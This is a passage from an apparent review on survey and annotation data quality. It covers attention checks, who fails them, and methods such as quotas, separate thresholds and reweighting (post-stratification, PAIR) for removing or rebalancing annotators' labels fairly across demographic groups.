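Rettig and Blom describe the usual kinds of attention check in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*. An instructed-response item specifies which option to choose. A bogus item has only one sensible answer, such as disagreeing with "I was born on the 30th of February". An instructional manipulation check puts an unusual request in the instructions, such as typing a set phrase into the answer box. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, call their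 checks screeners and recommend them for finding inattentive people.

Someone who clicks at random has a one in five chance of passing an instructed-response item with five options, and a one in 25 chance of passing two such items. Careful people sometimes fail attention checks because they take an impossible statement as a figure of speech. Others fail on purpose: Rettig and Blom cite work by Silber and colleagues in which a small share of people deliberately ignored the instruction.

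Test questions are harder to write for subjective tasks. If the "known" answer to whether a comment is toxic is only the team's opinion, the question measures agreement with the team. For example, a test that counts every reclaimed slur as toxic would fail annotators who recognise friendly use. Factual questions, such as whether a comment mentions a police officer, avoid this problem because their answers do not depend on the annotator's values.

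A team needs many repeated items to tell careful annotators from random clickers. Suppose careful annotators repeat their answer to a yes-or-no question 75% of the time, in line with the work by Abercrombie and colleagues described earlier, and random clickers do so 50% of the time. If the team repeats ten items and removes everyone who gives the same answer on five or fewer, it catches 62% of the random clickers and loses 8% of the careful annotators. It also misses any spammer who labels every comment "not offensive", because that person's answers always match.

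### Who fails

Some of the best evidence comes from the German Internet Panel, which recruits its members at random from the general population. In November 2018, Rettig and Blom gave 4,026 members a question about Germany leaving the European Union. The text above it asked them to click the survey's logo instead of answering. The logo normally does nothing, so people were very unlikely to click it unless they had read the request. Rettig and Blom randomly varied the length of the text from 58 to 347 words. The pass rate was 79.4% with the shortest version and fell to 64.9%, 57.5% and 41.1% as the text got longer.

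With other personal attributes held constant, women had higher odds of passing than men (odds ratio 1.44), and people with the most education had twice the odds of those with the least (2.01). Every older age group had higher odds than people under 29. The next table shows approximate removal rates, calculated from the published make-up of the sample before and after exclusion. It also includes a speed check, which flags anyone who spent less than 300 milliseconds per word on the page.

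| Group | Removed by the logo check | Removed by the speed check |
|---|---|---|
| Under 29 | 46% | 52% |
| Over 68 | 39% | 36% |
| Men | 43% | 44% |
| Women | 35% | 41% |
| Least education | 48% | 44% |
| Most education | 35% | 43% |

The speed check removes nearly equal shares of the most and least educated people, but only because two kinds of mistake cancel out. Among people who passed the logo check, and so had read the instruction, it wrongly flagged about 21% of the most educated and 13% of the least educated. Rettig and Blom suggest this is because highly educated people read faster. Among people who failed the logo check, the speed check missed about 15% of the most educated and 23% of the least educated. A check can therefore remove equal shares of each group without working equally well for each.

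Response time is also least informative for short texts, which make up much of annotation work. Response time and passing the logo check shared 50% of their variance when the text was longest, but only 6% when it was shortest, and even the shortest text was longer than a typical tweet.

Rettig and Blom conclude that removing inattentive people is likely to bias the remaining sample. They also acknowledge that someone with a settled opinion on EU membership might skip the text and still answer sincerely. Similarly, an annotator on the hundredth comment could skip the familiar guidelines and still label it sincerely.

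*Three Essays on Survey Methods and Their Applications to Measuring Political Behavior* (Li, 2022) reports a survey of 2,725 Californians that Li conducted with R. Michael Alvarez and others. The survey ended for anyone who failed any of its three attention checks, and 36% did. Younger and less educated people failed more often, but men and women did not differ.

More than half of these failures came from a single check, in which people had to type "government" in a box below a long list of political activities. Of those who failed it, 96% had left the box empty. They differed less from the people who passed than did those who failed the later checks. Li and co-authors argue that this check removed people for reasons that had little to do with inattention. Some may have overlooked the box, and others may have ignored an unexplained request.

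Earlier findings on who fails are mixed. In Rettig and Blom's review, some studies found men less attentive and others found no difference. Most of the studies they cite on age found younger people less attentive, but two did not. The evidence on education is hard to summarise because reviewers disagree about what a 2014 article by Berinsky and colleagues found. Li and co-authors describe their finding that less educated people fail more often as consistent with the article, while Rettig and Blom write that it found barely any difference. On race, Li and co-authors cite the same article as evidence that non-white people fail more often, but also cite conflicting work by Anduiza and Galais. The German analysis did not include race.

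### What removal does to the data

People who fail an attention check may still give good answers. In a later chapter, Li and Alvarez compared survey answers collected after the November 2018 election with official voting records. People who failed a check were more likely to misreport whether and how they had voted, but many answered accurately.

Removing inattentive people reduced the bias in the estimated share who had voted by mail, but not the bias in estimated turnout. Attention was unrelated to how people voted, but attentive people were more likely to have voted at all. Removing inattentive people therefore also removed non-voters, which made the sample less representative.

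The same could happen with toxicity labels. In Kumar and colleagues' data, people aged 18 to 24 flagged more comments than people aged 35 to 44. If younger annotators also fail checks more often, removing everyone who fails would reduce label noise while making the average judgment more lenient. Whether the data improved overall would depend on the size of the two effects.

Attention checks may also remove neurodivergent people. Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, compared 919 participants who met all the inclusion criteria with 33 who had failed attention checks. The 33 reported more symptoms of ADHD (mean score 55.3, against 44.1) and of autism (21.9, against 19.0). Both gaps are about half a standard deviation. The exclusion rule was lenient, removing people only if they needed at least four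 attempts at one multiple-choice question or seven across three questions, with feedback after every wrong answer.

However, these scores are self-reports rather than diagnoses, and they come from people suspected of answering carelessly. Random answers pull a total towards the middle of the scale, which raises symptom scores if most people score low. The concern is still plausible, because annotation requires sustained attention to a repetitive task, which people with ADHD often find difficult. Siritzky and colleagues suggest analysing the data with and without the excluded participants, which would show whether removing them changes the result.

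Careless answers can also make a small group's removal rate look much higher than it is. Suppose 1,000 annotators answer a yes-or-no question about whether they belong to a group that makes up 2% of the population, and 50 of them click at random. About 25 of those 50 will say yes, as will about 19 of the 950 careful annotators. A check that removed exactly the 50 random clickers would remove 57% of the group's apparent members and less than 3% of everyone else. Asking about identity twice, some time apart, would identify many of the false members.

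### Bad answers that pass

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* covers 62,639 people in six online samples. It counts a person as bogus if they reported living outside the country, gave several written answers unrelated to the questions, took the survey more than once, or always chose the approving answer. Bogus respondents made up 7% of the crowdsourced sample, an average of 5% of three opt-in panels, and 1% of two panels recruited by postal address.

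To pass the attention check, people had to choose "Silver", and 84% of the bogus respondents did. The speed check flagged anyone who finished in under three minutes, when the median was seven, and 87% of the bogus respondents took longer than that. Of the bogus respondents, 76% passed both checks. Raising the speed cutoff to four minutes would have flagged 5.6% of all respondents instead of 1.5%, but 75% of the bogus respondents would still have passed the speed check.

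The two checks worked least well on crowdworkers, who also label many datasets. The checks caught only 7% of the bogus respondents in the crowdsourced sample, compared with an average of 29% in the other samples. Bogus crowdworkers took a median of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for the rest. Pew Research Center had less precise timings for this sample, so it may have missed some who rushed. Pew attributes the high pass rate to many of these people reading the questions and trying hard to give acceptable answers.

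Not everyone in Pew's bogus category was careless. Someone who takes a survey twice, or takes one meant for residents of another country, may read every word. So the results show that the two checks miss many people whose answers a pollster would not want, but they don't show how many inattentive people the checks miss.

Pew used the wording of answers to six open-ended questions to identify 172 respondents as probable duplicates. They had used 150 different IP addresses, so a search for repeated addresses would have missed most of them. Written answers are weaker evidence today because anyone can use a language model to produce fluent, varied text.

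### Asking annotators for their reasons

Explanations let a team compare a label with the annotator's reasoning. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had the four annotators of VariErr, the logical-inference dataset described earlier, review their 1,933 pairs of labels and reasons. The annotators approved 88.6% of their own reasons, and 82.8% of the reasons had the approval of a majority of the other annotators.

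In one pair of sentences, the first says that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked this as a contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On review, the same annotator rejected that reason, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason. If the team had gone by the other annotators' verdicts, it would have kept a label that the original annotator had withdrawn.

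More often, peer review would have removed labels that the annotators who gave them still supported. The items began with an average of 1.76 distinct labels each. Removing labels that their own annotators no longer supported left 1.50 per item, while removing those that peers did not support left 1.28. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ranked the labels by how many peer approvals their reasons received. Of the 100 labels with the least support, only 47 were errors according to the later judgment of the annotators who gave them. Peer review can therefore help identify labels worth checking, but using it to decide which labels to remove would bring back the problem with agreement scores.

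Self-review has limits too. Annotators saw everyone's reasons before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. A spam annotator could approve everything. The method is also slow, since each annotator spent about 26 hours on the labels and reasons and another 15 on the review. Three of the four were master's students in computational linguistics and the fourth was one of the researchers, so the results may not carry over to crowdworkers labelling toxic comments. *EVADE* (2025) studies language models that write and validate the reasons. This could save annotators time, but a model's validation does not show whether the annotator stands by the label.

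Highlighting words takes less effort than writing a reason and does not require fluent writing. In the HateXplain analysis by Muhumuza and colleagues, two annotators' highlights overlapped about as much when their labels differed as when they matched. A team might therefore keep an annotator who disagrees with other people's labels but highlights similar words.

Nobody appears to have tested highlights for identifying spam annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues did not compare the overlap in highlights with the overlap that random highlighting would produce, which could be high on a post of only a few words. Low overlap can also come from special knowledge, because the one annotator who recognises a coded insult may highlight words that everyone else ignored. Asking such an annotator for a reason would be safer than removing them.

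### Designing a fairer check

The best-tested advice is to keep the text of an attention check short. Rettig and Blom found lower pass rates for longer checks, and because they assigned the lengths at random, differences between the people who received each version are unlikely to explain this. But they found no consistent evidence that group differences depended on length, so shortening a check may remove fewer people without making removal rates equal across groups.

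A check should also be easy to see and unambiguous, and should state its purpose. The empty boxes in the California survey support this advice but do not prove it, because that check differed from the others in several ways. Rettig and Blom cite more direct evidence from Silber and colleagues, who found that people followed the instruction more often when they received a better explanation of its purpose.

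Teams should also require more than one failed check before removing an annotator. The next table gives a hypothetical example with three checks, assuming that failing one does not change a person's chance of failing another.

| Annotators | Chance of failing each check | Removed after one failure | Removed after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and fluent | 10% | 27% | 3% |
| Careful but less fluent | 20% | 49% | 10% |
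| Careless | 70% | 97% | 78% |

Removing annotators only after a second failure spares most careful annotators and still removes most careless ones. Among careful annotators, the gap in removal rates between fluent and less fluent people shrinks from 22 percentage points to 8, but the less fluent are now removed at nearly four times the rate of the fluent, up from nearly twice. If someone fails every check for the same reason, such as poor English, a second failure adds little information and the rule protects them less. The lenient rule used by Siritzky and colleagues still excluded people who differed from the rest in their reported traits.

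It makes sense to write checks in a language that annotators read well, but none of these studies tested whether this makes removal fairer. Only 21 people chose the Spanish version of the California survey, too few for a useful comparison. A team with multilingual annotators could randomly assign the language of the check and compare failure rates. It could also compare failure rates on each check between groups before removing anyone. If one check accounts for most of a group's failures, its wording or placement may be the cause.

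## Removing labels in set shares from each group

Shorter and clearer checks may remove fewer people overall but still remove more from one group than another. A team could instead decide in advance what share of labels to remove from each group. Mokhberian and colleagues, whose entropy and silhouette filters do not account for who gave a label, suggest this in one sentence about their work's limitations. They would "discard weighted portions of data from each demographic group" to keep a more balanced set, or prioritize keeping data from minorities. They do not say how to set the weights and tested neither option, and no later study appears to have tested them on groups of annotators.

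The news articles would be the best of their three corpora for a first test. Annotators for that corpus were recruited to match the US population in gender and political affiliation, so a researcher with those records could compare removal rates between conservatives and liberals. The Reddit corpus had only five annotators, so a group there could be one person.

### From suggestion to procedure

A team could carry out the proposal in five steps.

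1. Score every judgment and, before deleting anything, work out what share of each group's judgments a single threshold would remove.
2. Rank the judgments within each group from worst score to best.
3. Choose how many judgments to drop from each group.
4. Drop that many from the bottom of each group's ranking.
5. Calculate the removal rates again, for each kind of item as well as overall.

The second audit is needed partly because some scores, such as the silhouette coefficient, depend on the rest of the data, so each round of removal changes those scores for the remaining judgments.

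The third step depends on what the team wants to achieve. Equal rates take the same percentage from every group and leave the groups' shares as they were. A target share aims for a particular make-up, such as each group's share of the population. Priority for the minority takes judgments from other groups first. If group g gave n_g of the N judgments and the team removes R in total, a target share s_g means dropping

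r_g = n_g − s_g(N − R)

judgments from that group. When the target is the share the group started with, the formula gives equal rates. A negative result means that the group has too few judgments to reach the target, even if it loses none.

### What each choice costs

Suppose group A gave 800 judgments and group B gave 200. A criterion flags 8% of A's judgments (64) and 20% of B's (40). Dropping all 104 lowers B's share of the data from 20% to 17.9%. If the team instead drops 104 judgments at the same rate from each group, 83 come from A and 21 from B, and B's share stays at 20.0%. Taking all 104 from A raises B's share to 22.3%. The team can't reach 25% with 104 removals, because it would have to drop 200 of A's judgments even if B lost none.

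Whether B benefits depends on how many of its flagged judgments are label noise. In this hypothetical example, the criterion catches all the noise in both groups, and 40 of A's 64 flagged judgments are noise (5% of all A's judgments). In the table, either 10 of B's 40 flagged judgments are noise (also 5% of B's total) or 30 are (15%). Noise and sincere dissent are assumed to be evenly mixed in B's ranking.

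| | One threshold | Equal rates | All from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from A / from B | 64 / 40 | 83 / 21 | 104 / 0 |
| B's share of the remaining data | 17.9% | 20.0% | 22.3% |
| Unflagged judgments removed from A | 0 | 19 | 40 |
| If 10 of B's 40 are noise: B's sincere judgments lost / noise kept | 30 / 0 | 16 / 5 | 0 / 10 |
| If 30 of B's 40 are noise: B's sincere judgments lost / noise kept | 10 / 0 | 5 / 14 | 0 / 30 |

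If B makes mistakes no more often than A, equal removal rates save 14 sincere judgments and keep 5 wrong ones, which many teams would accept. If B makes three times as many mistakes, equal rates save only 5 sincere judgments and keep 14 wrong ones. Giving B full priority would then leave 15% of its data wrong, and a model trained on that data would learn a distorted version of what the group thinks.

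In the equal-rates column, A also loses 19 judgments that the criterion had passed. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, criticises a method that drops samples to reduce a model's bias because it sacrifices real data for mathematical parity. The team could lower B's rate to A's 8% instead of raising A's, and drop 64 judgments from A and 16 from B. B would keep its 20% share, and the dataset would lose 80 judgments instead of 104.

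### Equal flag rates in outlier detection

Researchers have tested related ideas on groups of records, texts and images. The closest match is outlier detection, the search for unusual records such as fraudulent payments. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that the majority's habits may define what counts as mainstream behaviour, so that a detector flags minorities more often. In a simulation in *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) found that as they made one group smaller relative to the other, the detector flagged its members at a higher relative rate.

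Shekhar and colleagues then describe almost exactly the procedure above, in which a team ranks records within each group and flags an equal fraction of each. They reject it because it requires knowing a person's group when making the decision. They call this disparate treatment, and it is unlawful in settings such as employment. Their own detector uses group membership only during training, which penalizes any correlation between outlier scores and group membership and any departure from the original detector's ranking within each group. On six datasets, including tweets divided by whether they were in African American dialect, it flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates on average and largely preserved the original rankings.

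The legal objection is weaker when a team only deletes judgments from a training file, because the team isn't making a decision about the people who gave them. If annotators lose pay or future work when their labels are removed, the objection is stronger, because the team would be applying different standards to workers of different races. A team can reduce the legal risk by paying everyone and applying the quotas only to the data.

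Equal rates across groups also don't guarantee accuracy. Shekhar and colleagues point out that flagging people at random would produce equal rates, as would flagging true outliers in one group and random members of the other. Ranking within groups prevents this only if the ranking is sound, and it may not be for subjective labels, because these scores often place sincere dissent near the bottom.

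### Separate thresholds for each group

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) gives each group its own threshold instead of removing a fixed share of its labels. It adapts confident learning, which flags a label when a model assigns another label a high enough probability. The adapted method, DeCoLe, trains a separate model for each group and calculates the thresholds from that group's items alone.

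They first tested DeCoLe on 10,000 artificial records, 70% of them from a majority group. They changed 40% of the minority group's true "yes" labels to "no" and 20% of the majority group's true "no" labels to "yes". All other labels had a 5% chance of being wrong. The two groups needed very different boundaries between "yes" and "no", and ordinary confident learning, which used one model for everyone, fitted the majority better. After it cleaned the data, a larger share of the minority group's true "yes" cases were labeled "no" than after random removal. DeCoLe found more of the wrong labels in both groups, and a larger share of the labels it removed were wrong.

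The second test used posts about young adults and about seniors. Li and colleagues treated answers to a single question about hate speech as the labels to clean, and a measure covering eight aspects of hatefulness as the truth. DeCoLe found more of the discrepancies between the two than ordinary confident learning did, with similar precision, and left fewer hateful posts labelled as harmless. However, the people who built the eight-aspect measure had removed inconsistent raters, so it already excluded some people's disagreement.

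In this test, the groups were the people the posts targeted, and the annotators could have come from any background. The same method could in principle work for groups of annotators. For the jokes that offend only a minority group, a model trained on that group's judgments alone would give "offensive" a probability near 1, rather than the 0.2 given by a model of the whole pool, so the method would keep the group's answers. But the group's model would have only a fifth of the data to learn from, and it would make the answer of any member who found the jokes harmless look like an error. Removal rates could still differ between groups, because DeCoLe sets no quotas.

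### Quotas based on a model's errors

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) set quotas in *DRoP* to shrink large image datasets, not to remove mistakes. They found that a filter can look good on average but fail badly on some classes. One method with strong average accuracy removed whole classes from CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, when it cut the set to a tenth of its size.

DRoP trains a preliminary model on all the data and measures its error rate on each class. If the team wants to keep a fraction d of the dataset, the fraction it keeps of class k is

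d_k = d × e_k / ē,

where e_k is the model's error rate on that class and ē is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Where the formula gives more than 1, the team keeps the whole class and spreads the surplus over the others. Within each class, it chooses what to keep at random. When Vysogorets and colleagues halved CIFAR-100 in this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, at a cost of less than 6% in average performance. Accuracy on the worst group also improved in a test with photographs of land and water birds, where the groups were combinations of bird and background.

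In the example, these quotas would favour B heavily. Suppose a model mispredicts 20% of A's judgments and 40% of B's. If the team keeps 896 of the 1,000 judgments, DRoP keeps all of B's and removes 104 of A's. If the team keeps 500, DRoP keeps 333 from A and 167 from B, and B's share rises to a third. That makes sense if the model does badly on B because it has seen too few of the group's judgments, but if B's labels are noisier, the rule keeps more of the noise.

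The random choice within classes may be the more useful idea for annotation. In Vysogorets and colleagues' tests, it generally protected the worst classes better than choosing examples by score. With annotators, a random choice also leaves the balance of opinion within a group unchanged on average. A team that needs to drop unflagged judgments from A to reach a target share should therefore draw them at random, since the next judgments in the ranking may well come from A's own dissenters.

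### Audits of what filters remove

Researchers can audit a filter before setting any quotas. Hong, Kohno and colleagues did this in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), with a filter that keeps images whose captions match them closely according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. The filter kept 30% of 12.8 million pairs. The dataset had no demographic records, so the researchers used software to infer the gender of people in a sample of single-face images. With one technique, the filter kept 608 of 2,444 images grouped as female (25%) and 847 of 3,070 grouped as male (28%). Male images therefore outnumbered female ones by 26% before filtering and 39% after. With another technique, the gap grew from 42.1% to 63.9%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the group that initially had fewer images also lost a larger share of them.

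The removal rates in the first result, 75% and 72%, are close, but when a filter discards most of the data, even a small difference in rates can considerably change the make-up of what remains. When a filter removes little, a large relative difference can have a small effect. In the example of groups A and B, B's removal rate is two and a half times A's, but B's share falls by only about two points because 80% of B's judgments survive, compared with 92% of A's. An audit should therefore report both the removal rates and the groups' shares before and after filtering.

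An audit may find no difference in removal rates between groups. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Khan and colleagues, 2024) compared the records that common error detectors flagged in five datasets on income, credit and heart disease. Missing values were more common among historically disadvantaged groups, but the study did not find sufficient evidence that the other problems, including suspected label errors found by confident learning, were linked with sex, race or age. Those labels mostly record facts about the people described, so the result may not apply to judgments of offence. It still shows why a team should measure removal rates before assuming that they differ.

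### Dissent within a group

Removing the same share of labels from each group can still greatly change the opinions recorded for one group. Suppose 40 of B's 200 judgments concern the arrests in Baltimore. B labeled 30 of these "subversion" and 10 "fairness", while A mostly chose "fairness". At equal removal rates, B has to lose 21 judgments.

If the score compares B's judgments with everyone's, the "subversion" judgments rank lowest. The team drops 21 of them, leaving 9 for "subversion" and 10 for "fairness", and B's view appears to have reversed. If the score compares B's judgments only with each other, the "fairness" judgments rank lowest. The team drops all 10 of them and 11 judgments on other subjects, and B appears unanimous, at 30 to 0. In both cases B keeps 179 judgments, exactly the share of the data the team intended.

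Comparing the balance of opinion within each group before and after removal would expose both problems. To avoid them, a team can rely on evidence other than agreement, such as attention checks or annotators' own reviews of their labels. It can also remove less, as Fleisig and colleagues advise, since even with quotas the filter determines which annotators are removed within each group.

Balanced removal also loses most of its benefit if the team then takes a majority vote. In the joke example, the minority is outnumbered 94% of the time, so keeping its judgments changes few aggregated labels. Mokhberian and colleagues encourage future work on models that can represent different beliefs and backgrounds, and their proposal makes more sense for such models.

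### Groups that make more mistakes

Some groups can make more labeling mistakes than others, for instance because some annotators are reading a second language. Removing the same share of labels from each group then leaves more noise in one group's data than in another's. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows a related problem with models' predictions: forcing a classifier to treat groups alike can do harm if the training labels are noisier for one group and nobody accounts for this. Its experiments used artificially corrupted labels.

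Correcting labels instead of dropping them does not avoid the problem. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) added group-dependent errors to standard datasets and compared six correction methods. The method that reduced discrimination the most also lowered predictive performance. On a subjective task, correction would also credit annotators with answers they never gave.

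Giving each group an equal chance of losing a sincere judgment may be a better aim than equal removal rates. In the example, the single threshold removes 24 of A's 760 sincere judgments, or 3.2%. If only 10 of B's flagged judgments are noise, it removes 30 of B's 190 sincere ones, or 15.8%. If 30 are noise, it removes 10 of 170, or 5.9%. To match A's 3.2% loss, the team should drop about 8 of B's judgments in the first case and about 21 in the second. The right removal rate for B is therefore 4% or 11%, depending on how many of its flagged judgments are noise, which the team cannot determine from the scores.

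Shekhar and colleagues consider a similar condition, under which true outliers in every group have the same chance of being flagged. They could not enforce it directly because they did not know which records were true outliers. Annotation teams, however, can ask annotators whether they stand by their labels. In a dataset of this size, a team could ask about all 104 flagged judgments and drop only those the annotators withdraw, which would make quotas unnecessary. In a larger dataset, it could ask about a random sample from each group and use the answers to set the rates. The sample should include unflagged judgments too, since flagged ones alone would make every group look more error-prone than it is.

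### Small and overlapping groups

B's 20% removal rate may be mostly due to chance. If B's 200 judgments came from four people with 50 each, a few unusual annotators could account for the whole gap between the groups. If stable differences between people also make up a tenth of the variation, as assumed before, the standard error of B's removal rate is about 7 percentage points, and that of the 12-point gap is slightly larger. The gap is then only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so a quota based on it could be correcting for one person's habits.

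Dividing people more finely makes this worse. Five racial groups, two genders and four age bands produce 40 combinations, so a pool of 100 annotators would average two or three in each. Treating each attribute separately keeps the groups larger but can miss losses concentrated in one combination, such as Black women. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men gave 100 judgments each, and a filter removes 20 from Black women, 20 from white men and none from the others. The removal rate is 10% for each race and each gender, even though it is 20% for Black women. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method but still handle attributes separately, because many small groups could make the results unstable.

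Leaving small groups out of the analysis does not protect them. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities during data preparation by dropping categories with few members. Hong and colleagues did not report combinations with fewer than 10 samples, which is reasonable for publishing a rate but leaves those people unprotected. When a group is small, someone can read all its flagged judgments. A team could set a minimum number of annotators for automatic quotas and, in smaller groups, remove a label only after asking the annotator who gave it.

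### When the team drops whole items

Quotas for each annotator group work when a filter removes single judgments or whole annotators, but not when an entropy filter drops whole items. If every annotator judged every item, the audit will show equal removal rates across groups whichever items the team drops.

In the example with the spam annotator, the minority group called 50 of the 100 comments offensive, and the majority group called 30 offensive. A filter that drops the 20 disputed comments removes 20% of each group's judgments. Both groups then call 30 of the remaining 80 comments (37.5%) offensive, so the filter has removed the difference between them.

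A team can check whether cleaning removes minority annotators' judgments by comparing how often each group uses each label before and after. It could also limit the share of items it drops from any one subject or dialect, or score individual judgments, as the silhouette coefficient does.

### Missing and sensitive data

To use this method, the team needs to know which group each annotator belongs to. Some annotators will decline to say, and counting them with the majority leaves them unprotected. Suppose a quarter of group B does not answer and is counted with A. If B's flagged judgments are spread evenly among its members, the audit shows removal rates of 8.7% for A and 20% for B. The measured gap is about the same as before, but 50 of B's judgments now fall under A's quota. Treating "not stated" as a separate group would at least show whether the filter removes those annotators' judgments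 unusually often.

Inferring the missing answers is risky. Hong and colleagues had to infer gender and race from pictures, and they note that the software makes more errors on some groups than on others and leaves out non-binary people. An annotation team can ask people directly, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that calls for more demographic reporting should not lead researchers to collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary, unsafe or ethically inappropriate. For a content moderation project, sexual orientation could be both the most relevant attribute and the most dangerous to record.

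Someone outside the cleaning team could hold the demographic data and report to the team only the removal rates for groups above a minimum size. This is enough for an audit, but quotas would also require that person to rank and remove labels within each group. If this is too risky, the team can limit removals by subject and ask annotators about their flagged labels without knowing anyone's background.

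## Reweighting the labels that remain

Reweighting gives each of a group's remaining judgments more influence instead of dropping other people's. It can therefore bring a group up to its target share even if the group gave too few judgments to begin with, which removal quotas cannot do. The method comes from survey statistics, where pollsters use it to correct samples that contain too few people from some groups. It can restore a group's share of the data exactly, but not the opinions that cleaning has removed.

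### Weights from population shares

Pollsters call the simplest version post-stratification. Each member of group g gets the weight

w_g = P_g / S_g,

where P_g is the group's share of the target population and S_g is its share of the annotators. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 10% of the annotators, its members get a weight of 2 and everyone else gets 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. *KorNAT* (2024), a benchmark of how well language models reflect Korean social values, used weights of this kind on its survey answers. People aged 60 and over make up 19.96% of Korea's population but made up only 11.47% of the respondents, so weighting by age alone would count each of their answers 1.74 times.

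To average weighted judgments, a team multiplies each one by its weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights. To train a model, the team can multiply each judgment's contribution to the loss by its weight.

*balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a guide to Meta's weighting software, states two assumptions behind such weights. Among people with the same recorded attributes, the chance of being in the sample must not depend on the answer they would give. Every kind of person in the population must also have some chance of being in the sample, because weights cannot represent a group with no members in it. Individual texts often fail the second condition. In the earlier joke example, about a third had no judgment from the minority group. Weights then correct the dataset as a whole, and for those texts the model has to rely on what it learns from the group's other judgments.

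Weighting on several attributes at once requires the population share of every combination, such as Black women aged 18 to 24. When a team knows only the totals for each attribute, it can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the first attribute, then the second, and repeats until all the totals match. Raking can't correct losses that cancel out in those totals, as in the earlier example where a filter removed 20 of 100 judgments each from Black women and white men but none from Black men or white women. Black women's judgments would stay at 22% of the data after raking, instead of 25%. Post-stratification on the four combinations would give Black women's judgments a weight of 1.125 and restore the 25%.

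*Kpop* (2021) uses an invented poll to show how far off the result can be. In the poll, 80% of college-educated women support a policy, compared with 20% of everyone else. The sample has the right shares of women and of graduates, but too many of its women are graduates. Matching each attribute separately leaves the estimate at 42.5%, when the true figure is 35%.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an average less precise, because it depends more heavily on a few people. The effective sample size measures this loss:

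n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people whose average would be about as precise as the weighted average. Suppose a pool has 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and a filter removes only members of B. The team then reweights the remaining people so that B counts for 20% again.

| Members of B left | People left in total | Weight for A | Weight for B | Effective sample size |
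|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 83 |
| 5 | 85 | 0.85 | 3.4 | 63 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 36 |

In the last row, the filter has removed 18 people, but the estimate is as imprecise as if it had removed 64. Each of the two remaining members of B now accounts for a tenth of the result, even if that person is unusually strict.

Teams often cap large weights to limit this. Capping B's weight at 3 in the last row would raise the effective sample size from 36 to 71, but it would cut B's share of the total from 20% to 8%.

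The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that weights are unrelated to answers, while teams reweight because they expect the groups to answer differently. It also assumes that judgments are independent, which they are not when each person judges many texts. The effective sample size describes only the overall average, and any estimate of group B's views still rests on two people, whatever their weights.

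### Whole-number copies in PAIR

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied post-stratification to annotators by copying judgments according to their weights. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), multiplies all the weights by the same constant and rounds the results to whole numbers. Each judgment then appears that many times in the training data.

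In their worked example, half the population belongs to type A and half to type B, but each tweet has six judgments from A and three from B. The weights are 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 for A and 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR includes each of A's judgments once and each of B's twice. Each tweet then has six labels from each type, but the effective sample size of those 12 labels is only 8, because a copy adds no new opinion.

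Rounding can undo the correction. Scaled weights of 1 and 1.4 both round to 1, so PAIR would copy nothing. Multiplying them by 5 gives 5 and 7, which is exact but makes the dataset more than five times as large. Weighting the loss directly would avoid this problem. Eckman and colleagues mention that option but tested only copying.

They started with 3,000 tweets, each judged by 15 people for offensive language and for hate speech. For each tweet they drew 12 of the 15 judgments at random and calculated p, the share that were yes. They then simulated the two types of annotator. Type A said yes with probability p − β and type B with probability p + β, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The size of the bias, β, ran from 0.05 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05. They built four datasets for each value.

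| Dataset | Judgments from A per tweet | Judgments from B per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, same size | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, the language model that Mokhberian and colleagues had also used, on 2,000 of the tweets. They used 500 more to tune it and the last 500 to test it, and averaged the results over five random seeds. To measure calibration, they took the average gap between p and the model's predicted probability of a yes. They also calculated the F1 score of its yes-or-no answers.

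For offensive language, the model trained on the adjusted data was about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative data, at every level of bias. The models trained on unbalanced data had larger calibration errors, which grew with β. F1 hardly differed between the four datasets, though it fell for all of them as β increased.

In the simulation, F1 did not reveal the imbalance because even the largest bias changes the majority label only on tweets where p is between 0.50 and 0.65. With nine judgments from A and three from B, the expected share of yes answers is p − β/2, so that bias lowers the share by only 15 percentage points. A team that checks only accuracy or F1 could therefore overlook an unrepresentative pool, even though the model's probabilities are too low on nearly every tweet. Those low probabilities matter whenever a platform acts on them, for instance by sending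 every post above 30% to a reviewer.

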